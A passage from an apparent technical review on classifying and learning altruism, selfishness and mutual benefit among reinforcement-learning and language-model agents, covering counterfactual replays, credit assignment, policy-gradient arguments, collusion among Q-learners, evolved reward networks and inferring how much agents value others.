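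Using the same seed doesn't always give both copies the same luck. Suppose a simulator draws a random number for a coin's position whenever someone picks up the last coin. If the actor picks up one extra coin in one copy, every later coin there may appear in a different place than in the other copy. Fixing the random outcome of each event separately is better, because the tenth coin then appears in the same place in both copies.

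Small effects can take a large number of replays. Suppose an action really costs the actor 0.2 points and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3. For the 95% interval to extend no more than 0.2 on either side of the average, the number of replays $n$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1.96 \times 3}{\sqrt{n}} \le 0.2, \qquad n \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times 3}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 860$$

Even with 860 replays, the interval has only about a 50% chance of excluding zero, because the measured average will be closer to zero than −0.2 about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,770 replays, each with two runs. For an effect of 2 points with the same standard deviation, about a dozen replays give a 50% chance.

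Altruism may be hard to confirm when the actor loses little, even if the recipient clearly benefits. If the recipient gains 2 points and the actor loses 0.2, a few dozen replays can show that the action helped the recipient, but not whether it was altruism or mutual benefit. The right result to report is then "helping, own effect unclear".

Labelling many actions also produces errors by chance. If 1,000 actions clearly help the recipient but have no effect on the actor, the 95% interval for the effect on the actor will exclude zero in about 50 of them, and these will be wrongly labelled altruism or mutual benefit. Adding replays until the interval excludes zero makes such errors more common, so the researcher should fix the number of replays in advance.

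For environments that can't be rerun, Kim and colleagues propose a counterfactual world model, a network that takes what happened and predicts how it would have differed under another action. Their example is a planet with three suns whose movements are too chaotic to predict. Forecasting from scratch would require predicting the suns' movements, but someone looking back already knows how they moved and only has to work out whether sheltering a day earlier would have helped. Kim and colleagues found that counterfactual world models were easier to learn than ordinary world models when the environment was harder to predict than the effects of actions.

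Several models of luck can fit the same data but give different answers about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Kim and colleagues show that this doesn't matter for training, which depends on averages. For the same reason, the average effects that determine a label are safer to rely on than a claim that a particular agent would have been unharmed on a particular day.

### Teams of language models

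COMA compares an action with every alternative, which is impossible when the action is a message that could contain any text. Researchers can instead sample a few other messages that the agent might have written. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a replay method called C3. C3 goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes an alternative, and lets the later agents finish the task. It does this several times for each alternative, then compares the alternatives' average rewards.

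Chen and colleagues compared C3, which uses replays, with a learned critic. In their two-agent team, one model planned the solution to a maths problem and the other wrote the answer. To build a reference ranking, they completed the task 16 times from each alternative message and ranked the messages by average reward. With 4 runs per alternative, C3 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Two independent references had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score that could be expected. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, and it still scored below C3 when given four times as much data. This is strong evidence for preferring replays in a system like this one, although the critic needs no extra runs once it has been trained.

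Replays are still unreliable for early messages in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each set of alternative messages in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for the first message in the two-agent team but 0.01 for the first message in a ten-agent chain, mainly because the alternatives in the long chain hardly differed in their effect on the final reward. Based on their reported variances, detecting a typical difference would take roughly 500 runs of each message. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey that covers C3, also notes that the computation required grows with the length of the run and the number of messages.

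Removing a whole agent takes less computation. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a "Thinker" that reasons about a maths problem and a "Solver" that reads the reasoning and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. The Solver's credit can't be calculated this way, because without the Solver there would be no answer. With one training algorithm, using this credit instead of a shared reward raised all four models' accuracy on a standard maths test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. With another algorithm, it reduced one model's accuracy on the same test from 87.0% to 84.4%. Calculating the credit also took extra computation, so the comparison was not quite equal.

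An agent's estimated effect can have opposite signs depending on whether we remove the agent or replace its message with a typical one. Suppose a Solver answers 50% of problems correctly alone and 80% with a typical plan from the Thinker. A poor plan that leads to 70% is 20 points better than no Thinker but 10 points worse than the Thinker's usual plan. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two comparisons a bias because they want to measure the value of the message, not the agent. The bias adds the same amount to the score of every message at that point in the run, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can change a score's sign and therefore the action's label.

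### Why a team score isn't enough

All these methods for language models measure effects on a single shared reward, so they cannot identify all four categories in Hamilton's table. If the actor and the recipient always receive the same reward, an action's effect on the actor always equals its effect on the recipient. Every action that changes the reward must then be classified as mutual benefit or spite, never as altruism or selfishness.

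An example from Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, shows what the shared score leaves out. Two agents each answer a question, and a router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point. Suppose the point goes only to the agent whose answer the router picks, and compare agent 1's presence with its absence, when the router would always pick agent 2:

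| Correct answers | Effect on agent 1 | Effect on agent 2 | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents' | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1's | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Only agent 2's | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing to the total but takes 0.8 points that agent 2 would otherwise have earned. This is selfish, but it can't be detected from the total alone. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that training an agent only on the points it wins gives it an incentive to take points from its competitors in this way.

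They also prove that the rewards alone, without a record of what each agent did, cannot show who contributed. Two systems can have the same distribution of rewards even though an agent strongly influences the reward in one and not at all in the other. Even with complete records, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group once agents interact, because what an agent adds depends on who else is there, as with the bonus for helping together.

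To classify actions in a team of language models, researchers must therefore define a separate payoff for each agent. If the agents work for different companies, the payoff could be the profit each company makes from the task. If they work for the same user, it could be each agent's own subtask score minus its computing costs. Replays can then measure both effects without extra runs, because each run shows what every agent received. If the agents have no separate interests, researchers can still measure how much each one contributed, but the four labels don't apply.

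### Hidden state and irreversible actions

A replay is only as good as the saved state. In Coins, the state is a small grid and the agents' memories, which are easy to copy. Language-model agents may also use websites, databases and other people's software. Chen and colleagues divide such systems into three cases:

| Case | Example | What a replay can show |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains everything that matters | Agents that read only one another's saved messages | The effect, apart from sampling noise |
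| Something random is missing, but the researcher can draw it again | A search tool that returns a random sample of results | The average effect, with more noise |
| Something else that matters is missing | A website that has changed since the original run | Possibly a wrong answer, however many runs there are |

Chen and colleagues treat a system as having hidden state unless a researcher can show that it belongs in one of the first two rows. To avoid this classification, the researcher needs a record of the inputs, outputs, software versions and side effects of every tool call, the contents of any lasting memory, and the decisions about which agent acts next.

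Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, conclude that if an agent has changed something outside the conversation, a replay requires a snapshot of the whole environment, along with the random seeds. Suppose an agent deletes a shared file that a colleague's agent needs an hour later. Restoring only the text of the conversation to the moment before the deletion doesn't bring the file back. In the replay where the agent is supposed to leave the file alone, the colleague's agent still can't find it, so the deletion appears to have had no effect.

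Replays can also do damage, because an agent that emails a customer or makes a payment would do it again in every run, and 860 replays would send hundreds of emails. Researchers therefore need to run both copies in an isolated environment with simulated versions of the outside services. They can play back the services' recorded replies only as long as the agents make the same requests as before. If the baseline action leads an agent to make a new request, the researchers have to simulate the reply, and the measured effect then depends partly on how realistic that reply is.

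## Whether agents trained only on their own reward learn costly help

If an agent learns only from its own reward and knows exactly what each of its actions is worth, training should remove any help that leaves it worse off than its best alternative. Real agents work from estimates, try things at random and carry habits from one situation into another, so some costly help can survive. Training can also fail to teach agents to help when helping would increase their own reward.

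### The argument against costly help

Many algorithms, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), follow the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network's weights $\theta$ raise the agent's expected return fastest. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write it in a form that for agent $i$ amounts to

$$\nabla_\theta J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid s_t)\, A^i_t\right]$$

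The first factor is the change in the weights that makes agent $i$'s action more likely. The second, $A^i_t$, is the action's advantage for agent $i$, and its sign determines whether the update makes the action more or less likely. No other agent's reward appears in the formula. If the recipient later returns the help, that benefit counts towards $A^i_t$, but the help may then be mutually beneficial.

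Suppose an agent trained only on its own reward can choose whether to help its partner. If it helps, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 3. The agent starts by helping half the time, and a single weight sets that probability through a logistic function. With a step size of 1, one exact gradient update lowers the probability to 44%, and a hundred updates lower it to about 1%. These figures would be the same if the partner gained 300 points instead of 3.

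With three or more actions, an action with a negative advantage can become more likely for a while. Suppose an agent forages 30% of the time for 5 points, helps 10% of the time for 2 and smashes 60% of the time for 1. Its average is 2.3, so helping has an advantage of −0.3. An exact update lowers the network's raw score for helping, but it lowers the score for smashing much more, and some of the probability taken from smashing goes to helping. But as the agent forages more, its average approaches 5 points, the advantage of helping approaches −3, and the probability of helping falls toward zero. Exact updates stop changing the agent's behavior only when every action it still takes gives it the same return.

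Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents trained only on their own reward learn costly help, using a game called Escape Room. At every step, each agent stays put, pulls a lever or goes to a door. Pulling the lever costs 1 point. If at least half of the agents pull on the same step, the door opens and each agent there gets 10 points. With five agents, the best possible total is 17 points, when three pull the lever and two go to the door. If two agents are pulling and two are at the door, the fifth loses 1 point by pulling instead of staying put, but the two at the door gain 20 points between them. Independent PPO agents never learned to pull the lever.

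Taking turns at the lever would have earned every agent an average of 3.4 points per episode. But PPO increases an agent's return only within a single episode, so taking a turn at the lever adds nothing to the agent's return for that episode.

The same limitation removes help that works by changing how others learn. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, analysed a game with ten agents, in which contributing costs 1 point and adds 3 to a pot that all participants share equally. If everyone takes part, a contributor gets back only 0.3 of its point. Some agents could also be punishers, who contribute and then pay a further $k = 0.35$ for each defector to take 2 points from it. Punishment can benefit the group by deterring defection. For a learner following its exact gradient, the incentive to punish minus the incentive merely to contribute is

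$$-k \sum_{j \neq i} \theta^{j,D}$$

where $\theta^{j,D}$ is the probability that agent $j$ defects. If each of the nine others defects a third of the time, punishing is worth 1.05 points less than contributing. That is exactly what the punishments cost. The deterrent effect is missing because the gradient treats the other agents' policies as fixed. Agents therefore learn to leave punishing to others, and in this version of the game every starting population ended without cooperation.

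### Agents that share a network

Engineers often train several agents with one set of weights. It is tempting to think that such agents will learn to help each other, since whatever benefits one copy benefits the shared network. Normally they don't, because the shared update just adds up the agents' separate updates:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a^i \mid s)\, A^i\right]$$

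Each term in the sum still multiplies an agent's $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a^i \mid s)$ only by that agent's own advantage. The recipient's gain would encourage the actor's help only if the sum also included terms that multiply the actor's gradient by the recipient's advantage $A^j$.

Suppose two copies of a network play the game in which helping lowers the helper's score by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and both help with probability $p$. Each copy's expected score is $-p + 3p = 2p$, so both would score higher if $p$ rose. But the update compares helping with not helping for one copy at a time, holding the other copy's behaviour fixed. Helping always scores 1 less in that comparison, so the update lowers $p$ for both.

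The 3 points do reach the shared network through the recipient's own experience, where they count towards whatever action it took on that step. But the recipient would have received them whatever it did, so on average they don't change the update.

Agents that share weights can still behave differently. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* proposes using one network for a whole population to save computing, with an identifier in the input so that different agents can learn different policies. To make agents that share weights value each other's rewards, a designer still has to change the reward or the learning update.

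### Exploration and estimation errors

Exploration is the simplest reason an agent might keep helping at a cost to itself. An "ε-greedy" agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. If its two actions are helping and not helping, and ε = 0.1, it will go on helping 5% of the time however much helping costs. Other algorithms add a bonus for keeping behaviour random. In a one-step choice with a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best policy helps with odds of $e^{-c/\tau}$ to 1, where $c$ is the cost. If $\tau = 0.1$, the agent helps about 27% of the time when helping costs 0.1 points, but only about once in 22,000 times when it costs 1 point.

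Costly help that comes from exploration doesn't depend on what the recipient gains. Researchers can detect this by giving the agent another action that costs the same but benefits nobody. If the agent takes both actions equally often, the helping is just exploration.

Estimation errors can produce much more cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied pairs of ε-greedy Q-learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent kept an estimate of each action's value and, after each round, updated only the estimate for the action it had taken. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could reward or punish the other for earlier choices, yet pairs could spend most of their time cooperating.

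The game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 shows how this works, if we ignore future rewards:

1. While both agents help, each gets 2 points a round and rates helping at about 2.
2. One agent occasionally tries not helping and gets 3, so it comes to rate not helping more highly and switches.
3. Its partner now gets −1 for helping, and soon switches too.
4. With neither helping, both get 0, and their ratings of not helping fall quickly.
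5. They rarely try helping during this phase, so they still rate it at close to 2. Once not helping falls below that, they go back to helping.

The agents mistakenly rely on estimates of the reward from helping that date from when their partner also helped. Both make this mistake at about the same time because each one's reward depends on both agents' actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". They proved that it disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, and such algorithms learn to defect.

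More exploration also prevents cooperation, because agents that often try helping while their partner refuses soon learn that it loses points. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the time spent cooperating falls to zero once the exploration rate, ε, passes a threshold, which is higher when the incentive to cooperate is greater. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that agents without memory can always settle into permanent defection, whatever the settings.

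This is the best evidence that agents trained on their own reward can keep helping at a cost, but whether helping is costly depends on the period measured. In any single round, helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Over the rest of training, though, an agent that always refused to help would teach its partner to refuse too, and would lose the phases in which both help. Taking part in the cycle therefore counts as mutual benefit when compared with always refusing. The agents reach this outcome by accident, since neither algorithm estimates how its own choices affect the other's learning.

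Spontaneous coupling may also explain why agents trained only on their own payoffs sometimes cooperated in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. These ε-greedy Q-learners all defected when they could recognise each opponent, but some cooperation appeared on networks where each agent had to treat all its neighbours alike.

### Old habits and distant costs

An agent may help where it doesn't pay because it can't tell the situation from one where it does. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained independent agents on a range of two-player games. Each player has 4 coins and either keeps them or puts them in a pot, which the game multiplies by a factor $f$ and splits equally. Contributing therefore changes a player's own payoff by $2f - 4$ and the other player's by $2f$:

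| Factor $f$ | Own effect of contributing | Other effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | +1 | Altruism |
| 1.5 | −1 | +3 | Altruism |
| 3.5 | +3 | +7 | Mutual benefit |

Suppose an agent can't observe the factor $f$. If $f$ is 3.5 in 60% of its games and 1.5 in the rest, contributing gains it 1.4 points on average, so training on its own reward will make it contribute every time, including in the games where this is altruism. But if it meets all three values of $f$ equally often, contributing loses it a third of a point on average, so it will learn never to contribute, even when both players would gain.

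Orzan and colleagues gave their agents a noisy reading of $f$. This uncertainty reduced contributions both in games where contributing was costly help and in games where it was mutual benefit, and agents still defected in the fully competitive games. The uncertainty didn't preserve altruism, and most of the help it eliminated would have benefited the helper.

Help carried over from an earlier situation should fade if the agent keeps learning and can recognise the new one. It faded when Eccles and colleagues left river-cleaning agents with copies of themselves. If an operator stops training before deployment, no update removes the habit, so the agent can go on helping at a cost to itself for as long as people use it.

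Costly help can also last if the helper's loss comes so late that training gives it too little weight. Suppose a delivery robot hurries to clear a path for another. It gains 1 point for arriving early and the other robot gains 3, but hurrying drains its battery, which loses it 2 points a hundred steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as only 0.73 points, so the robot's net gain is 0.27 and training encourages hurrying. Without discounting, the robot has a net loss of 1 point. A researcher who trains on the discounted return but reports the undiscounted total would call this altruism, and more training would not remove it.

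Such a mismatch is easy to create. For example, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 but judged them by their undiscounted score over 1,000-step episodes.

### A cleaner that still gains

Some help looks costly only because the helper ends up with much less than the recipient. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. With selfish rewards, all ten runs ended with one agent cleaning the river and the other collecting apples. The averages imply that the pair earned about 120 points per episode, of which the cleaner got about 20.

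This doesn't contradict the policy-gradient argument. The free rider did no cleaning, so if the cleaner had stopped, the apples would have stopped growing and both agents would have earned next to nothing. Compared with never cleaning, the cleaner's work gained it about 20 and the free rider about 100, which is mutual benefit. The cleaner might still have cleaned more than was best for itself. To find out, a researcher would have to replay episodes with a little less cleaning.

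### Hidden gifts

The policy-gradient argument rules out some kinds of help, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn the rest. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025, published 2026), Malenfant and Richards built a task in which an agent loses nothing by helping and both agents gain reward, but almost every method they tried failed to learn it.

Two agents move around a four-by-four grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door. If both doors are open, each agent gets another point and the episode ends. Since there is only one key, the first agent has to open its door and then drop the key for the second. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet, so Malenfant and Richards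 call the dropped key a "hidden gift".

Malenfant and Richards also describe gifts such as a dropped key as altruistic, but in Hamilton's terms dropping the key is mutual benefit. An agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key, so there is "no disincentive for leaving the key". If it drops the key and its partner uses it, the agent gains 1 point and the partner gains 1.5. Compared with dropping it, keeping the key leaves the agent 1 point worse off and the partner 1.5 points worse off, which is spite.

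They tested nine algorithms, each in ten training runs with different random seeds. Each run used 32 parallel copies of the environment, with 10,000 episodes in each copy. The networks had a form of memory. The algorithms fell into several groups:

| Algorithms | How they learn | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Combine the agents' values into a team value | Key drops fell to zero, and agents ended up holding or avoiding the key |
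| MAVEN | Adds more systematic exploration | Key drops fell to zero |
| COMA | Compares each action with the agent's average behaviour, using a shared critic | Occasional drops, but training became unstable and success collapsed |
| MAPPO, SAF | PPO with a shared critic; SAF also lets agents communicate | Agents opened their own doors but almost never dropped the key |
| IPPO | PPO with separate networks | One agent dropped the key more often as the other dropped it less |
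| Plain policy gradient | A shared policy network with a separate critic for each agent | Few drops and a little success |

All nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Random agents sometimes drop the key by chance, but training mostly removed this behaviour. The results also confirm that sharing weights isn't enough to make agents give up the key, since MAPPO's agents shared all their networks and still kept it.

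The task is hard because dropping the key earns a reward only later, and only if the partner finds the key, carries it to its own door and opens it, all within 150 steps. Early in training, the partner hasn't learned to do this, so dropping the key usually earns nothing. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door also risks losing the 0.5 points. An agent can therefore learn to stop dropping the key before its partner has learned to use it.

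Malenfant and Richards first told the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key, but success stayed below random. They then gave each agent a record of its own last action. With this record, the plain policy-gradient agents did much better than random, though their success varied a lot. The record probably helped because an agent could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. The other algorithms they tested, COMA, MAPPO and QMIX, still failed.

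The order of actions in the record mattered more than its length. One past action worked as well as eight or sixteen, while two or four gave worse results. When Malenfant and Richards shuffled a record of eight actions, success fell almost to zero.

Agents that had the action record were also trained with different rewards. A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made cooperation develop faster. A penalty for holding on to the key led agents to avoid the key altogether. Without the shared reward, agents never cooperated, and without the reward for their own door, they cooperated much less. This selfish reward evidently helped cooperation develop by first teaching agents to use the key.

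The most reliable fix was to add a term to the update to account for how the shared reward changes as policies change. The best version of this term used only the agent's own policy and made success vary less between episodes. Reversing the term's sign made agents compete for the key and stop dropping it.

The task is tiny, and richer observations or a better memory might make it easier. Still, it shows that a lack of helping in trained agents is poor evidence that helping would have reduced their reward. Each agent was missing out on its largest reward, though someone who counted key drops might conclude that the agents were protecting their own interests. Forcing an agent to drop the key in a replay, with a partner that knows how to use it, would reveal the missed reward.

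### Rewarding agents for what others gain

Researchers who want costly help usually add other agents' rewards to the training reward. Suppose an agent trains on its own points plus half of its partner's, and helping still costs 1 and gives the partner 3. If the partner trains in the same way, the effects are as follows:

| Reward counted | Own effect | Other effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | −1 | +3 | Altruism |
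| Training reward | $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = +0.5$ | $3 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = +2.5$ | Mutual benefit |

The policy-gradient argument still applies, but to the training reward. Helping now raises the agent's training reward by 0.5, so exact updates encourage it, even though it leaves the agent with fewer points. With a weight $w$ on the partner's points, exact updates encourage helping if $wb > c$, which is Hamilton's rule with $w$ in place of relatedness. Here $w$ must be more than a third.

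Whether an agent "trained only on its own reward" can learn altruism depends partly on what counts as its own reward. Training works against altruism if the phrase means environment reward, but if it means whatever number the algorithm maximises, an agent can learn behaviour that is altruistic when measured in environment reward and keep it indefinitely.

When Wei and colleagues trained both agents on the pair's average reward, one agent still did all the cleaning, but it cleaned more than when each agent was trained only on its own reward. The cleaner's score fell from about 20 points to about 5, while the other agent's rose by about 75, bringing the pair's total from about 120 to about 180. Measured by environment reward, this looks like altruism, but both agents' training had changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cleaner's choice.

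*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* used genetic similarity as the weight. Each of 64 agents had a different genotype of six genes and played a prisoner's dilemma against all the others. The agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see their genotypes or remember their past moves. They learned to cooperate with an opponent when the share of matching genes was greater than the cost divided by the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, for example, an agent should help the 41 others that share at least three of its six genes and refuse the 7 that share fewer than two. For the 15 that share exactly two, helping and refusing give the same training reward. The result was the same whether the agents all started as cooperators or all started as defectors.

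Most methods of this kind need every agent to know the others' rewards, which is unrealistic outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw happen to others. For example, an agent that has received 10 points for reaching the open door can estimate what another agent gets for reaching it. With suitable settings, agents using these estimates reached the best possible total in Escape Room.

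One method added the estimates to the reward. The other left the reward and the critic unchanged and added the estimates to the number that weights each action in the policy update. With the second method, the agent learns costly help even though its reward function and critic reflect only its own reward. Establishing that an agent learned only from its own reward therefore requires checking the policy update as well as the reward function.

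Costly help of this kind can fall on very few agents. In a five-player Clean Up, the most productive agents trained on the others' true rewards collected about 1,530 apples per episode between them. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. That agent lost no points by cleaning instead of doing nothing, because it would have had none either way, but it probably gave up a lot by not joining the others in the orchard.

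Agents that used their own estimates and disliked inequality shared the work instead. Each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the total was only 12% lower. In Escape Room, however, the same agents went to the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues tried a running record that gave less weight to an agent's gains if that agent had been ahead. This spread the cost, but the total return fell to about a quarter of the best possible because the agents had no way to tell whose turn it was.

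### Evolved motivations

In 2018, Wang and colleagues let the weight on others' rewards evolve instead of choosing it by hand, using five-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a policy network and a small reward network. The reward network used every player's recent performance to compute an extra reward, which the agent added to its points from the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the policy on the sum, while an evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the more successful reward networks.

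The result depended on how success was measured. When each agent had its own reward network, judged by that agent's own score, and players met at random, groups in Cleanup did no better than agents without reward networks, which earned a total of about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. Evolution selected for points from the game, so it favoured selfish motivations.

Two changes produced cooperation. In one, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank, so that cleaners mostly played with other cleaners. In the other, players still met at random, but all five shared the same reward network, which was selected through evolution based on the group's total score. Both did about as well as an earlier hand-designed reward.

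Grouping cooperators together had no effect on agents without a reward network. They still learned only from their own points, and meeting other cooperators didn't change how many points they gave up by cleaning. Agents learned costly help within their lifetimes only if they had a motivation that rewarded it. For that motivation to evolve, its benefits had to go to agents that shared it.

The evolved reward networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, an agent only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network was more complex, perhaps because an agent also has to object when others take too much.

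### Selection without learning

Evolution can also act directly on behaviour. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a wall. After each delivery, a robot's neural network determined whether it kept the reward, worth $c$ points, or gave the other seven $b$ points to split equally. The robots didn't learn during their lives, but those with higher scores passed on more copies of their 33 genes, which set the strengths of the network's connections.

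Waibel and colleagues combined five ratios of cost to benefit ($c/b$) with five levels of relatedness, which they set by putting clones in the same group. They ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than $c/b$ and rare whenever it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Unrelated robots ended up sharing almost nothing, even when sharing gave the others 100 times what it cost.

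A little costly sharing remained where selection opposed it, because mutation kept reintroducing it. Stronger selection against sharing left less of it. Mutation here plays the role that exploration plays in reinforcement learning.

Selection can push helping below the level that chance would produce. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* paired simulated robots either with clones or with unrelated partners. Helping became common among the clones. To measure how often robots in unrelated pairs helped by accident, the researchers made their partners invisible to them. These robots helped less when they could see their partners, so they were actively avoiding helping.

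Groups of clones are also a useful comparison for agents that share a network, since all eight robots have the same connection strengths. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for keeping a food item, while sharing it gives the others 3 points in total. If each robot delivers one item, each gets 1 point if they all keep their items and 3 points if they all share. A gene for sharing changes all eight robots at once, so selection favours it. Policy gradient training would adjust the same shared network according to how each robot's choice affects its own reward. Sharing lowers that reward by 1 point each time, so the robots would learn to stop sharing.

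## Inferring how much an agent values others from its choices

In the experiments above, researchers chose a training reward and then observed the behaviour it produced. With a person, or a language model whose training mixed many objectives, they instead have to infer what the agent values from its choices. They can't do this from the four labels alone, because different motives can have the same effects.

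Suppose two residents each clear the snow from a drive shared with a neighbour. Both residents need their cars, so clearing it counts as mutual benefit. One would have cleared the drive even if nobody else used it, so the neighbour's gain is a by-product. The other counts the neighbour's gain as a reason to do the work. Even a perfect measurement of the effects would not distinguish the two residents. The difference would show only on a day when neither of them needs a car but their neighbours do, and clearing the drive takes an hour with no benefit to the person doing it.

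To put this in points, let $w$ be the weight an agent places on the recipient's reward. As with the weighted training rewards above, it helps if $wb > c$, where a gain to itself counts as a negative cost. With a recipient who gains 3 points, two agents would choose as follows:

| Own effect of helping | Agent with $w = 0$ | Agent with $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Helps | Helps |
| −1 | Does not help | Helps |
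| −2 | Does not help | Does not help |

When helping benefits the helper, both agents help, so their choices give no evidence about $w$. When helping has a cost, only the second agent helps, and it stops when the cost exceeds 1.5 points. Dividing this threshold by the recipient's gain of 3 points gives the weight, $1.5/3 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A single choice gives only a bound on the weight.

### Raising the cost of helping

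In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to reinforcement-learning agents. They borrowed it from animal research, where an experimenter might require 2 responses for a reward, then 4, 8 and 16, until the animal gives up. Their example is a charity volunteer who may want to help the community or may want to impress a date. If the date moves to another site and the volunteer stops coming, the second explanation looks more likely.

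Mao and colleagues simulated an orchard in which a tall agent can pick fruit from both trees and shrubs. Red and yellow fruit look the same to the tall agent and give it the same reward. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds only 30% of the time when it tries to pick from a shrub. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

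The cost of helping came from a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. A wider desert meant the tall agent had to walk longer without eating if it went to help. Desert sizes ranged from 0 to 15 in training and from 0 to 20 in testing. The agents' networks stayed fixed during testing, but each had a memory that let it adjust to the layout.

Each tall agent lost some training reward whenever it got ahead of the short one:

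$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is a running total in which older rewards count for less, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this "inequity aversion". Agents A, B and C had $\beta$ values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Helping fell as the desert widened, but agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C gave no help once the cost rose. The test therefore ranked the agents correctly by $\beta$. But each value of $\beta$ had only one agent, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

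These results don't give a value for $w$. The penalty disappears when the short agent catches up, and the tall agent can also reduce it by eating less, so $\beta$ measures a dislike of being ahead, not a fixed weight on the other's reward. The width of the desert also doesn't measure how many points the tall agent gives up by helping. The tall agent can eat yellow fruit, so after one crossing it could feed itself and help in the same place. Measuring the points it gives up would take replays with and without the help.

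Mao and colleagues concluded that they could not yet say anything about the agents' moral cognition because they had not run a necessary control. An agent that keeps helping at a high cost may simply be insensitive to all costs. They therefore proposed two criteria: the agent should be relatively insensitive to the cost of helping, and it should still respond to the cost of a morally neutral action. A researcher could, for instance, check whether the tall agent also crosses a wide desert for a trivial gain to itself. Mao and colleagues tested only the first criterion. They doubted that their agents would pass the second, and thought the tall agents would probably behave the same even if the short agent were gone.

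In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 units of money and let it decide how much to give to an anonymous recipient. It gave 46.4% on average. They point out that this generosity might come from a general pattern for social decisions or from cues in this game. To investigate, they found internal features whose activity differed between prompts for a generous and a selfish player, and changed that activity directly.

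Pushing the features in the generous direction increased giving, including in versions where each unit given was worth a quarter of a unit or four units to the recipient. It also raised the model's average investment in a trust game from 16.4% to 43.2% of its money. But it hardly changed the answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles with no social element, so the features do more than make the model write larger numbers.

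This is good evidence that one mechanism influences several social decisions, but not that the mechanism is a weight on the recipient's gain. In the original game, the change moved the model towards an equal split, which a rule of dividing things in half could also produce. The puzzles don't replace the control that Mao and colleagues wanted, because nothing in them had a cost.

### Inferring the agent's own reward as well

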